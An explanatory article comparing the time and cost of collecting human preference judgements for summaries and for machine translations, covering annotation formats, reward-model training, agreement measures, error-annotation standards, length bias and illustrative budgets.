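# Why human preference data costs more to collect for summarisation than for machine translation

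## What are human preference judgements, and what are they used for?

A human preference judgement is a person's choice of the best of two or more texts produced for the same input. Developers of language models collect thousands of these judgements to compare how well their systems write and to train new ones. The cost of a judgement depends on what the person has to read and decide, and both differ between summaries and translations.

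*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a typical example. A 20-year-old man posts on Reddit the day before his first date, asking what to bring and do. He met the girl a few days ago, and they plan to cycle to the beach. Two language models have each summarised his post in a few short sentences. One summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago but not that this is his first date. The other mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves, but not that the two have already met. An annotator (a person paid or asked to judge outputs) reads the post and both summaries, then picks one. Neither summary contains a plain error, so the annotator has to decide which omission matters more.

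Summarisation turns a document into a shorter text that conveys its main content. Machine translation turns a text in one language into a text in another with the same meaning. In both tasks, the system's input is called the source. Many datasets also contain a reference, a summary or translation written by a person and used as a standard of comparison. In the beach case, the reference is the young man's own summary of his post. Annotators of translations usually work through a text in segments, mostly single sentences or paragraphs, while annotators of summaries have to consider the whole source.

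For one translation judgement in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) showed university students two English versions of a German sentence in which a speaker describes her work as a patients' advocate. One version translated the phrase as "a patient woman", the other as "the patient's lawyer". Both versions contain other errors, but someone who reads both languages can largely decide which is better by comparing individual phrases.

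### Choosing and rating

Instead of choosing between outputs, an annotator can rate a single output on a scale. Stiennon and colleagues used both formats. For training data, their annotators compared two summaries and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. To assess quality in more detail, annotators rated single summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Unlike a choice, ratings show whether two outputs are both good or both poor. But people use scales differently, so one annotator's 4 may be another's 3.

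Choosing between two outputs is often thought to be easier than rating each one. Gao, Meyer and Gurevych (2019), in *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation*, cite controlled experiments in which people found giving preferences less demanding than giving ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the two methods on translations. They asked 14 students to choose between paired translations and 16 to rate the same translations one at a time on a five-point scale. The students who chose found their task slightly easier (5.7 against 4.8, where 10 means very easy). They were also more consistent when they judged the same translations again, though the difference was not statistically significant. Agreement between students was almost the same for both methods, and was slightly higher for ratings once the researchers had corrected for each student's tendency to mark high or low.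 This experiment therefore gives little support to the belief that choices are more reliable than ratings for translation.

A third format, error-span annotation, is common in translation. The annotator marks the words that are wrong and grades how serious each error is, and the translation with fewer and lighter errors counts as better. The best-known protocol is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Comparison does seem to help with this format. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) reports that annotators who saw two translations side by side marked the errors common to both more consistently than annotators who saw one translation at a time.

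### Testing systems and training them

The older use of preference judgements is evaluation. To find out which of two systems writes better, researchers show annotators outputs from both and count how often each is preferred. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often annotators preferred a model's summary to the reference. A model trained on human judgements won 61% of the time, while a model ten times its size that had only imitated references won 43%. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli and colleagues (2018) compared machine translations with professional ones in the same way and let raters declare a tie. The number of comparisons needed depends on how much the systems differ. In the simulations in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025), pairwise comparison worked best when the outputs differed by a clear margin.

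The other use is training, which needs far more data. In principle, developers could ask people to judge every output a model produces while it learns. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of the field by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues (2023), rules this out in general as too expensive and too slow. Developers therefore collect a limited number of judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It takes a source and an output and returns a single number, which is higher for outputs that annotators would probably like more. Developers then train the writing model to produce outputs that score well, without asking a person each time.

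The training rule for the reward model is short. Let x be the source, and let r(x, y) be the score that the reward model gives to output y. For every pair that an annotator has judged, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

−log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_other) )

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In words: subtract the score of the rejected output from the score of the preferred one, read the difference as the probability that a person would prefer the first, and penalise the model the more, the lower that probability is. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output is 2 points ahead, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so the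 numbers have no natural zero. The assumption that score differences govern choices in this way is known as the Bradley–Terry model, and it is much older than language models.

Training methods have changed a good deal since 2020, but the judgements they rely on still take the same form. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lists pairwise comparisons among the main ways AI systems learn what people prefer. Some newer reward models first write a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and then judge the outputs against it. *C2* (2026) derives these rubrics from plain pairwise preferences. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also starts from pairwise judgements, for tasks where no program can check an answer against a known truth.

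### Why one judgement is worth so little

A choice between two outputs has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit of information. Gao and colleagues conclude that systems that learn from preferences therefore need a great many of them. They mention a translation system that took hundreds of thousands of preferences from a simulated user to converge.

Five summaries of the same article can be ranked in 120 different orders. Identifying the right one takes nearly 7 bits of information, so an annotator must compare at least 7 pairs, even without making any errors. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that a project comes near this minimum only if it chooses each pair based on the answers so far, which is awkward when annotators work through large batches prepared in advance. If the project draws pairs at random, it needs about 29 draws on average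 to cover all ten possible pairs.

Many choices also provide less than the maximum of one bit. When annotators split evenly between two outputs, the standard loss treats the outputs as about equally good. Xing argues that one may instead be clearly worse in a way that takes effort to notice, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. In Xing's model, the number of judgements needed to tell which output is better grows with the inverse square of the attention annotators give to the difference, so halving the attention quadruples the number. This result is theoretical and doesn't come from measuring annotators' work on summaries, but leaving out something from the middle of a long article is plausibly a large fault that is hard to notice.

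More preference data improves a reward model, but slowly. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries and found that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues argue that a large shared set of preferences may work well for translation, because a model trained on it can handle many unseen texts. They doubt that this holds for summarisation, because what is important in a summary depends on the topic and the reader. For example, the fact that Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy belongs in a summary about the assassination, but hardly in one about Kennedy's childhood.

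### Measuring agreement

Since annotators disagree, projects usually have several people judge some of the same pairs and report how often their answers match. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators give the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it overstates how reliable the annotators are, because two people choosing at random between two options would still match about half the time.

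Chance-corrected agreement removes this part. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives as

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs when judging summaries. If each researcher chose each of the two possible answers equally often, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be about (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46. This is a little under halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

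The same 73% agreement can give a very different kappa. If both annotators pick the first output 80% of the time, they would match by chance in 68% of cases, and kappa drops to 0.16. If "tie" is allowed as a third answer and annotators use all three equally often, chance agreement is only 33% and kappa rises to about 0.6. Studies do differ in how they treat ties, since Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which someone was indifferent, while Läubli and colleagues counted a tie as an answer.

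Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, works for both ratings and choices, with any number of annotators. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The result depends on how the researcher defines the distance between two answers, such as whether a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Kreutzer and colleagues treated their five-point ratings as evenly spaced numbers and their pairwise choices only as an order, so the two alphas in their study use different definitions of distance. Raw agreement ignores distance, which is another reason not to compare a percentage directly with an alpha.

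Equal alphas can also describe very different data. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, construct two datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33, although their measure puts one at 0.26 and the other at 0.98. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, warned that kappa can be compared across studies only if the units of judgement were chosen in a comparable way. A sentence and a summary of an article are different units. Some studies instead report the average gap between two annotators' scores, which depends on the length of the scale and how much of it people use. If every output is decent and everyone answers 6 or 7 out of 7, the gap will be small whether or not the annotators can tell the outputs apart.

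High agreement between annotators does not prove that their judgements are right. James notes that crude guidelines can produce it, and that tight deadlines can too, because hurried annotators rely on the same superficial cues.

### From a judgement to its cost

Disagreement between annotators raises costs when a project has to compensate for it. Suppose, as a simplification, that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators find it independently and equally often. If they agree 73% of the time, each is right about 84% of the time, and a single choice carries roughly 0.36 bits of information instead of one. The project then needs nearly three times as many choices to get the same information. It can also assign several annotators to each pair. In OpenAI's 2020 project, a majority vote of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% but took three times the labour,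 and the team mostly used one annotator per pair so that it could label more pairs.

Any comparison of summarisation with translation has to keep four costs apart:

- **Time per judgement:** how long an annotator needs to read the source and the outputs and come to a decision.
- **Wage:** what an hour of a suitable person's time costs. Where a project pays per item, a slow judgement may cost it nothing extra, but James points out that careful annotators then earn very little and have a reason to hurry.
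- **Judgements lost or repeated because of noise:** the extra choices that a project must buy because people disagree or make mistakes.
- **Organisation:** recruiting annotators, writing instructions, training people, checking their work and answering their questions.

As an invented example, if a judgement takes three minutes and annotators earn $20 an hour, each judgement costs $1, and three annotators per pair bring that to $3. If the researchers also spend $10,000 of their own time on a set of 10,000 pairs, that adds $1 per pair. One of the four costs can rise while another falls. A translation annotator usually has to know two languages, which can raise the wage even where the reading takes less time. Organisation also costs more per pair in a small project, because the upfront work of writing instructions and training annotators is spread over fewer pairs.

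## What must an annotator do to judge a summary, and what to judge a translation?

Judging a translation differs from judging a summary mostly because a good translation contains everything in its source, while a good summary leaves most of it out. An annotator looks for places where a translation does not match its source, but with a summary has to decide whether it leaves out the right things.

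### Judging a translation

Annotators of translations usually see the source and the translation side by side, split into segments. They read each source segment and its translation, and look for anything wrong, missing or added. Sometimes they need the rest of the document, for example to find out which meaning of an ambiguous word is right, but they still know which part of the source to compare with each part of the translation.

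As an invented example, suppose a German clinic puts up this notice:

> Ab Mai verlegt die Klinik ihre Sprechstunde von Dienstag auf Donnerstag, außer in den Schulferien.

Two systems translate it into English:

- **Smooth version:** "From May, the clinic is moving its consultation hours from Tuesday to Thursday."
- **Stiff version:** "The clinic is from May moving its consultation hours from Tuesday to Thursday, except in the school holidays."

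The German sentence contains five pieces of information that an annotator can check one at a time: the start in May, the clinic's consultation hours, the old day, the new day and the exception for school holidays. The stiff version includes all five in an awkward order, while the smooth version reads better but omits the exception, so a patient who relied on it would turn up on the wrong day during the holidays. The stiff version is therefore the better translation, and an annotator can defend that choice by pointing to the last four words of the German. Someone reading only the English might well prefer the smooth version, because nothing in it shows that the exception is missing.

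### Judging a summary

Now suppose an annotator has to compare two summaries of this local news item, also invented:

The town library on Mill Street will close on 3 June for repairs to its roof, which has leaked since last winter's storms. The council expects the work to take five months and cost £410,000, about twice the estimate it published in January. It will pay the difference from money set aside for a new playground, which now has to wait until next year. During the closure, readers can borrow and return books at a temporary branch in the sports centre, open on weekday afternoons only. The children's reading hour will move to the primary school. Staff will store the local history collection outside the town, so researchers will have no access to it before November.

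- **Closure summary:** "The Mill Street library closes on 3 June for about five months of roof repairs. Readers can use a temporary branch in the sports centre on weekday afternoons."
- **Cost summary:** "Repairs to the town library's roof should cost £410,000, about twice the January estimate. To pay the difference, the council is postponing a new playground until next year."

To judge a summary, the annotator has to read the whole source text, because any sentence in it might contain something a good summary needs. Before showing annotators the post, Stiennon and colleagues had them read each summary alone and write down what they took it to mean. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

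After reading the source, the annotator decides what matters in it and checks each claim in the summaries against it. The opening sentence of the closure summary combines facts from two sentences of the news item, so the annotator has to find both. A claim that the source doesn't support can take longer to check, because the annotator has to search the whole text to be sure. Omissions are harder still to notice, because the annotator has to remember the source well enough to know what the summary could have included.

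Both library summaries are accurate. By a rough count, the news item contains twelve facts and each summary keeps five, but the only one they share is that the roof needs repairs. Both are 28 words long, so neither is more concise. That leaves the annotator to compare their choice of facts, and which choice is better depends on the reader. Someone who borrows books every week needs the closure summary, while someone deciding how to vote in the next council election would learn more from the cost summary. A historian who planned to use the archive in August would need a fact that both summaries omit.

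In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) dismissed the idea of a general-purpose summary. She argued that what a summary should be like depends on its source and its purpose, which includes the situation, the audience and the use. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) lists the uses in her scheme: helping someone find a text, preview it, refresh their memory of it, decide to read it, or do without it. A preview of the library item could just name the topic, but a summary that replaces the item needs dates and opening hours.

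Sparck Jones called a situation "tied" if we know who will use the summary, when and for what, and "floating" if we don't. Annotators often work in floating situations. In *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) reviewed collections of human judgements of summaries and found that the judgements often don't take into account what the summary is for and what its users want. Annotators then have to imagine a reader, and two annotators may imagine different ones.

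*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which a stated purpose helped workers agree on what a summary should include. For each of 100 news articles, averaging about 17 sentences, five crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) each wrote a summary and highlighted the sentences they had used. When the workers chose whatever they considered most important, an average of 5.4 sentences per article were highlighted by at least one worker, but only 0.6 by three or more. When the summaries had to answer three given questions, those averages were 4.5 and 1.4. The share of chosen sentences with majority support rose from about 12% to 31%.

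Giving workers a purpose therefore increases agreement considerably, though most choices still lacked a majority. The numbers probably overstate the disagreement, because two workers who took the same fact from different sentences count as disagreeing. Kryściński and colleagues read the summaries and found that workers in both versions had correctly identified the article's main topic and important parts.

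### The written standards

Projects write instructions to make annotators judge in the same way. For translation, the instructions can list most of what may go wrong. In the version of MQM used by Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, annotators work through a document in order and highlight every error they find, up to five per segment. They give each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and usually a subcategory. Omission and addition are both subcategories of accuracy. Then they choose a severity:

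- **Major:** the error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or stands in a prominent place.
- **Minor:** a reader would notice the error but would still understand the text correctly.
- **Neutral:** the annotator would have written something else, but the translation isn't wrong.

A formula turns these marks into a score by deducting 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and none for a neutral remark. It deducts only 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. In the clinic example, the smooth version loses 5 points for one major omission, while the stiff version loses 1 for one minor problem of style. Even with five minor errors, the most an annotator may mark in a segment, the stiff version would lose no more points than the smooth one.

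The weight of 5 for a major error is a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose the one that best combined stable rankings with an ability to tell systems apart. With a weight of 1, the two clinic translations would tie. Researchers make this choice once for the whole project, so an annotator does not have to decide how to weigh fluency against a missing fact. The annotator still has to decide whether an error is major or minor, which can be difficult.

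*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) simplified the procedure. Annotators using its protocol, ESA, still mark the wrong words and call each error minor or major, but they don't assign categories. For missing content, they mark a placeholder shown with the translation. Finally, they score the whole segment from 0 to 100. The instructions describe 0 as no meaning preserved, 33 as some, 66 as most, and 100 as perfect meaning and grammar.

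The final score avoids two problems with adding up errors. If a segment with two major errors were twice as long and equally bad, it would have four and lose twice as many points. One mistake can also affect several words, so that an annotator marks it more than once. The drawback is that annotators again have to weigh the errors themselves, although all the errors are highlighted for them.

ESA's tutorial shows translation annotators how heavily to penalise an omission, using the German for "The dog ran outside" as an example. If the translation has "walked" instead of "ran", the annotator should mark a minor error and give about 80 points. If it has "stayed inside", the error is major and the score falls to 20. A translation that leaves out the dog gets 5. In a summary of a long story, leaving out the dog could be a mistake or the right decision.

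For summaries, the instructions that Stiennon and colleagues wrote for comparing Reddit posts contain six questions:

- **Essence:** does the summary represent the post well?
- **Clarity:** is it easy to read, and does it express its ideas clearly?
- **Accuracy:** does it contain the same information as the post?
- **Purpose:** does it serve the same purpose as the post?
- **Concision:** is it short and to the point?
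- **Style:** is it written like the post?

According to the instructions, annotators should generally give more weight to the questions near the top, but there are no fixed rules for trading one quality off against another, and annotators will learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

These questions narrow the choice between the library summaries but do not settle it. The two are about equal on clarity, accuracy, concision and style. The closure summary fits the purpose slightly better if the news item is mainly meant to tell residents what will happen to their library, but the cost summary fits better if the item is meant to report on how the council spends money. The remaining criterion, essence, is first in the list and the hardest to define. Stiennon and colleagues asked for a summary that serves someone who cannot read the post, which rules out a teaser but does not specify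 what that person wants to know. For news articles, they told annotators to pay less attention to whether the summary matched the article's intent, so the standard changed with the type of text even within one project.

| | MQM | ESA | OpenAI's summary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the annotator judges** | One translated segment, in its document | One translated segment, in its document | Two summaries of a whole post |
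| **What the annotator records** | Errors, with a category and a severity | Errors, with a severity, and a score from 0 to 100 | A choice, with a degree of confidence |
| **Missing content** | An error | An error | A fault if the content was important |
| **How faults are weighed** | By a fixed formula | By the annotator, with the errors marked | By the annotator, with a rough order of priorities |

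In one pair from this project, the source text is by a woman who grew up without her mother and is planning her wedding. She is anxious about going to look at dresses with her future mother-in-law and has trouble organising her bridal party. One summary mentions both the dresses and the bridal party but says she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she doesn't quite say. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three the accurate one. The researchers picked this pair to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical.

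Many pairs of summaries are much easier to judge. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two examples from the same data. In one, the summaries describe a person's relationship with a married man, and all 22 annotators rejected the confusingly written one. In the other, both summaries ask whether to revisit childhood places on a road trip across the US, and one also asks for the best route. The annotators split 11 to 11. Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on how much the two summaries differ in quality. An even split may therefore mean that the summaries are about equally good, not that the annotators had different readers in mind.

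### Can summaries have an error list too?

Summarisation already has a good list of errors. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) describes PolyTope, which adapts MQM to summaries. Annotators mark the faulty parts of a summary, choose one of eight error types for each, and state which part of the sentence is affected, for example the subject or a number. Software then looks up the severity in a table, so annotators don't have to judge how serious each error is.

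This removes much of the freedom in OpenAI's instructions, but the annotator still has to decide what matters in the article before marking an omission or an addition. In MQM, a translation has an omission if content from the source is missing, whereas in PolyTope a summary has one only if a *key point* is missing. An addition in a translation is information that the source doesn't contain. In PolyTope, it can also be source material that is unnecessary or irrelevant.

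Additions and omissions account for nearly all the errors that annotators found in good summaries. BART, the best of the ten systems in the study, made 254 errors in 150 summaries of news articles. Of these, 135 were additions, 115 were omissions, and four were of other kinds, such as a repeated phrase or a misrepresented fact. An annotator who checked only facts and grammar would have found almost no errors.

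Still, PolyTope's results suggest that annotators can learn to make these decisions similarly. On 20 documents, the correlation between annotators' scores was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement is probably easier to reach on news articles than on novels or legal documents, because journalists tend to put the most important information first. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to select the most important sentences in news articles, nearly 60% of the selections were in the first third.

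Summarisation projects also lack a shared vocabulary. Gooding and Mansoor cite a review that found more than 200 variations in the terms used in annotators' guidelines. Dai and colleagues point out that the same term can have different definitions. One project's definition of consistency covers all the facts in a summary, while another leaves out personal and social statements. Some differences are justified, since a doctor may find a summary of a medical consultation easy to understand when the patient does not. Translation projects adapt their standards too, as Freitag and colleagues did with MQM, but they can start from a detailed list whose main categories need little change.

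### Length as a confound

A longer summary can include more facts, so annotators who care about coverage will tend to prefer longer summaries. A researcher may mistake this for a preference for one system's writing. In translation, the source largely determines the length. A translator may use a wordier phrase, but any new information is an error.

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only Reddit posts whose reference summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Their models still learned to write longer summaries within the limit, because annotators preferred them. To estimate the effect, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict annotators' choices from the ratio of the summaries' lengths and the systems that had written them. They then used it to predict the choices annotators would make if both summaries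 were the same length. With this adjustment, the rate at which annotators preferred the models' summaries to the references fell by about 5 percentage points. The largest model trained on human judgements still won about 65% of the time, but length explained about a third of its lead over a model of the same size that had only imitated references.

The effect was larger for news articles. Annotators gave the first three sentences of an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7 as a summary, and gave the reference summaries 5.54. The three sentences were about 50% longer than the reference summaries. The researchers estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the same length, so length accounts for roughly four fifths of the difference.

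A reward model trained on such judgements can pick up the same preference. In another test, people edited summaries to improve them, and different annotators compared the edited versions with the originals. The annotators preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter. The larger of the two reward models scored the edited version higher 89% of the time when it was longer, but only 66% when it was shorter. It therefore undervalued improvements that shortened a summary, even compared with the annotators, who already seemed to like them less.

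Not all of this is bias. If the summary of the library item that mentions the closure also gave the cost, some readers would find it more useful and others too long. Stiennon and colleagues regard the right length as part of the task, since it depends on the weight a reader gives to brevity and to coverage. A project can either let each annotator decide what length is right or fix the length in advance. Fixing it makes summaries easier to compare, but the judgements are then less informative about summaries of other lengths.

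### Translations also have many right answers

Translation is open-ended too. Freitag and colleagues note that the set of correct translations of a text is large and usually unknown. The German notice could become "Starting in May, the clinic will see patients on Thursdays instead of Tuesdays, except during school holidays", and there are dozens of other good versions.

But all of these versions have to carry the same five pieces of information, so an annotator can accept an unfamiliar wording by comparing it with the source. Good summaries can differ in content as well as in wording. If a summary of the library item has room for five of its twelve facts, there are 792 ways to choose them. Most would make poor summaries, but more than one would make a good summary, and the source alone doesn't show which is best.

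Content isn always easy to separate from wording in translation either. Freitag and colleagues mention the measurement "1 inch", which a German translator can keep in inches or convert to centimetres. They left such decisions to their annotators, who were professional translators. In literary translation, tone and rhythm may be part of what the reader should get, so an annotator can't treat them as mere wording. An annotator can also be left with only personal taste for choosing between two fluent and complete translations. Under MQM those translations tie, because neutral remarks carry no penalty. The two library summaries have no errors either, but a tie would hide that each is clearly better for some readers.

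## How long does one judgement take, and what does it cost?

An annotator takes roughly two to five minutes to compare two summaries of a short text, and roughly one to six minutes to compare two translations of a segment. At $25 an hour, each judgement costs between about 40 cents and $2.30. The ranges overlap because the time depends on the length of the text, how thoroughly annotators look for errors, and how many outputs they judge after reading the source once.

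### Timing summaries

OpenAI timed its annotators in a project on summarising whole novels, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). The project split each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words. The annotators were fluent English speakers paid by the hour, and many had already worked on the company's Reddit summaries. A single comparison took them about 4 minutes, with 2.5 spent reading the passage and 1.5 comparing two summaries of it.

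To spread the reading over more judgements, the researchers usually asked for three comparisons per passage, pairing each of three summaries with the other two. Each comparison should then take 2.3 minutes, including about 0.8 minutes of reading, but in practice it took only 1.8. Wu and colleagues suggest that annotators saved time because each summary appeared in two of the three pairs. However, the three comparisons provide less information than three independent ones, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will almost always prefer A to C. Three summaries have only six possible rankings, so the comparisons provide at most 2.58 bits of information instead of 3.

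The 1.8 minutes apply to the shortest texts in the project. Annotators also compared summaries of longer inputs, which the researchers made by joining earlier summaries. In general, a set of three comparisons took 10 to 15 minutes, or 3.3 to 5 minutes per comparison. Annotators also rated each summary from 1 to 7, so some of these times may include rating as well as choosing.

For *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* (2024), Shaib, Barrow and colleagues paid seven professional proofreaders a flat fee of $325 each to evaluate three summaries of each of 100 news articles. The proofreaders reported spending 10 to 13 hours on the work, which the researchers estimated at roughly $25 to $30 an hour. Each article therefore took 6 to 8 minutes and cost $3.25. Ranking three summaries compares three pairs, so each pair took 2.0 to 2.6 minutes and cost about $1.08.

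This is close to OpenAI's result, but the proofreaders had a different task. For each article they answered four preference questions, including which summary best captured the main details and which had the fewest unnecessary ones. They also checked the summaries for writing problems and factual errors. They ranked the summaries before seeing the article on the next page, so their time includes reading the article, which did not inform the rankings.

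Crowd workers cost much less. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) paid $0.25 per judgement for pairs of Reddit summaries on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers judged each pair, so each pair cost $0.75. All 1,620 judgements cost $405 before any platform fees.

The researchers restricted the work to people in the US with at least 5,000 approved tasks, but they don't report how long a judgement took. At 25 cents a judgement, a worker would have to read the post and both summaries and choose the better summary in 36 seconds to earn $25 an hour. At OpenAI's pace of 4 minutes per judgement, the worker would earn $3.75 an hour. Reddit posts are shorter than the book passages, so the real wage was probably higher, but the low price depends on workers who read quickly or accept low pay.

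### Timing translations

Translation researchers usually report the time for one output, because their annotators score outputs separately. Kocmi and colleagues timed annotators on paragraphs translated from English into German. Because some annotators took breaks of several hours, the researchers calculated each annotator's median time and then averaged these medians. This gave 34 seconds per paragraph with ESA and 49 with MQM, which they reported as a 32% saving. When they pooled all the annotators' times instead, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds, and the saving was 23%.

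MQM and ESA judgements differ more in cost than in time, because the MQM annotators were specialists who earned double the hourly wage. An MQM judgement cost nearly three times as much as an ESA judgement. Freitag and colleagues collected three ratings for every segment in their own MQM project. At 49 seconds each, three ratings would take about two and a half minutes and cost about $1 at $25 an hour, or $2 at the specialists' wage.

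A newer experiment, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), tested how much time annotators save by judging several translations together. It used a version of ESA in which annotators see up to four translations of a document side by side. They still mark errors and score each translation, but in steps of 5 points. In the main campaign, professional translators judged nine machine translations and one human translation of 38 short English documents into Japanese, with segments of 10 to 120 words.

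| Translations shown together | Seconds per translated segment | Errors marked per segment | Seconds per error | Average gap between two annotators' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 40.5 | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 42.2 | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 35.3 | 17.0 points |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 38.2 | 19.0 points |

Showing three translations together cut the time per translated segment by 31%. Shared reading probably explains some of this, but annotators also marked fewer errors. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, so part of the saving may come from less thorough work. However, annotators' scores were closer together with three translations on screen, and the ranking of the systems was slightly more stable when the researchers used only part of the data.

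Annotators worked more slowly with four translations than with three. When asked how many translations they could handle at once, two annotators said two, three said three and one said four. The time saved also depended on the material. Judging three translations together cut the time from 81.1 to 43.0 seconds per segment for news, but hardly changed it for screenshots of social media posts.

In a smaller campaign with different annotators and only four translations, annotators who saw one translation at a time needed 167.3 seconds per segment, compared with 77.8 in the main campaign under the same protocol. They needed 151.0 seconds with the original ESA protocol. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the gap between the campaigns to the choice of annotators and systems. The error counts support this, since the slower annotators marked 3.5 errors per segment and spent 48 seconds on each.

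By contrast, the annotators who needed only 34 seconds with ESA in the English–German study marked one error per segment or fewer. The language pairs and texts also differ, and a median doesn't reflect the effect of a few very slow judgements. Still, much of the time in error-span annotation clearly goes into marking errors, so a judgement takes longer and costs more when the translation is poor or the annotator is meticulous.

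### A formula for the cost

These measurements fit a simple model. An annotator reads the source once and then judges one or more pairs of outputs:

time per pair = reading time / pairs judged per reading + judging time

The project pays for that time, for every annotator who judges the pair, and for any work it has to discard:

cost per pair = time per pair × hourly wage × annotators per pair / share of usable judgements

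One comparison of a book passage takes 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 minutes, which costs $1.67 at $25 an hour. Using three annotators per pair raises the cost to $5. If the project discards a fifth of the judgements because annotators fail its quality checks, the cost rises to $6.25 per pair.

The published times for translation include both reading and judging. An annotator who sees one translation at a time takes 77.8 seconds to score each, so a pair takes 2 × 77.8 seconds, or about 2.6 minutes. When three translations are shown together, scoring them takes 3 × 53.7 seconds and produces three pairs, so each pair takes 53.7 seconds. The preference is inferred from the scores, so a pair with equal scores can't be used.

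### A budget for 64,832 pairs

The following table shows the estimated cost of a set as large as OpenAI's 2020 collection of Reddit comparisons, assuming one annotator per pair, no discarded work and a wage of $25 an hour for everyone. The figures are illustrative and based on timings from the book project and the main contrastive ESA campaign, not on what OpenAI paid.

| Task | Minutes per pair | Hours | Cost |
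|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one pair per reading | 4.0 | 4,300 | $108,000 |
| Translations, shown one at a time | 2.6 | 2,800 | $70,000 |
| Summaries, three pairs per reading (calculated) | 2.3 | 2,500 | $63,000 |
| Summaries, three pairs per reading (measured) | 1.8 | 1,900 | $49,000 |
| Translations, three shown together | 0.9 | 970 | $24,000 |

Without shared reading, the summaries cost 54% more than the translations, so bilingual annotators could earn up to $38.60 an hour before the translations cost more. With three candidates per reading, the break-even wage is about $65 an hour if each summary comparison takes the calculated 2.3 minutes, and about $50 if it takes the measured 1.8. A wage of $50 is twice the baseline, and MQM specialists earned twice as much as the ESA annotators in the English–German study. A project that needs such specialists could therefore lose all of translation's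 cost advantage.

At the crowd price of $0.25 per judgement, with three workers per pair, the 64,832 summary pairs would also cost about $49,000. Three quick crowd judgements would therefore cost about as much as one judgement by an experienced annotator who spreads the reading over three pairs.

The translation estimate depends heavily on which experiment's timing is used. With the 167.3 seconds from the smaller contrastive ESA campaign, a pair takes 5.6 minutes and the full set costs $151,000, compared with $108,000 for summaries. With the 34 seconds from the English–German study, a pair takes just over a minute and the set costs $31,000. The highest translation estimate is nearly five times the lowest, a bigger difference than any between summaries and translations in the table.

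The comparison is also biased against translation, because a reward model needs only a choice between two translations, which would probably take less time than annotating both with ESA. Translation's time advantage is therefore plausible for short texts, but these experiments can't show how large it is.

### Longer texts widen the gap

A summary judgement costs more as the source gets longer, because the annotator has to read all of it. At the book project's reading speed of about 240 tokens a minute, every additional 1,000 tokens adds roughly 4 minutes. The next table uses a judging time of 1.5 minutes throughout, which is too low for long texts because checking a claim takes longer.

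| Length of source | Minutes per pair, one pair per reading | Cost at $25 an hour | Cost with three pairs per reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 4.0 | $1.67 | $0.97 |
| 1,200 tokens | 6.5 | $2.71 | $1.32 |
| 2,400 tokens | 11.5 | $4.79 | $2.01 |
| 4,800 tokens | 21.5 | $8.96 | $3.40 |
| A whole book (12 hours of reading) | 721.5 | $301 | $101 |

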